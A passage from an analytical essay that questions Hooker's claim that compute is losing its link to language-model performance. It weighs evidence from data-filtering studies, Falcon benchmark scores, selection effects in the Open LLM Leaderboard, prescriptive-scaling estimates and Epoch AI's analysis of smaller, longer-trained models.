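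This calculation is rough, because Patel and Han worked at a scale more than 25,000 times smaller than Gemma's. They expect better data to matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits when developers remove poor text. A large model can learn from far more text, and strict filtering may leave so little that developers have to repeat it many times, which can do more harm than including some poor text.

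They also warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Many of its advances make very large runs possible by keeping training stable and affordable on many thousands of chips. These advances don't make a small model more efficient, so experiments with small models show little of their value.

The choice of benchmarks may inflate the figure for data as well. Some recent collections use a classifier trained to pick text that will improve a model's performance. If that text resembles benchmark questions, part of the 12.0-fold gain comes from better preparation for the tests, and the gain would shrink if every model got the same practice.

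The cleanest way to control for differences in data is to compare models that share training data. Falcon's base models with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters score 27.8, 57.0 and 69.6 on MMLU, and 78.1, 85.3 and 88.9 on HellaSwag. They were trained on different numbers of tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But more compute clearly helped within the Falcon family, which Hooker uses as an example of more compute failing to help.

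### Small models on the leaderboard

Besides comparing single pairs of models, Hooker uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, to plot every model with more than 13 billion parameters that scored below the best model under that size. The number of such models grew over time, and she takes this as a sign that the relationship between compute and performance is breaking down.

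The plot compares the best small model with every large one, which exaggerates how often a typical small model beats a large one. Suppose there are 100 small and 100 large models, size adds 5 points on average, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best small model will score about 25 points above the small models' average and higher than about 98 percent of the large models, even though size improves scores on average.

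*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests Hooker's claim by estimating the near-top score for models of each size at different times. For 13-billion-parameter models, the near-top score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3 to 94 percent between the earliest and latest models in the data. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 to 52 percent, but larger models kept a clear lead. Hooker's observation holds up well in mathematics, where small models now come close to a perfect score, but much less well for knowledge.

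The estimated benefit of size also grew over the period on both tests, from 0.25 to 0.76 for mathematics and from 0.00 to 0.47 for MMLU-Pro on the scale of the fitted equation. We'd expect the opposite if size were ceasing to matter, at least for models near the top of their class. The late figure for mathematics is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the equation magnifies differences between scores close to 100 percent.

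Small models have also improved because developers now use far more compute to train them. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that a developer that expects heavy use of a model can save money by making it smaller and training it on more tokens. Training compute can then rise while model size stays the same. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size, but the newer base model used 7.5 times as much pretraining compute, according to Ruan and colleagues. It scored 79.2 on MMLU, compared with 69.8 for the older one. Someone who judged scale by parameter count would credit the whole gain to better methods.

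Hooker's criticism of the laws still applies. A regulator has to judge one model at a time, and two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in their data and post-training. Compute can therefore be a poor guide to a particular model's abilities, even if more compute would have improved that model.
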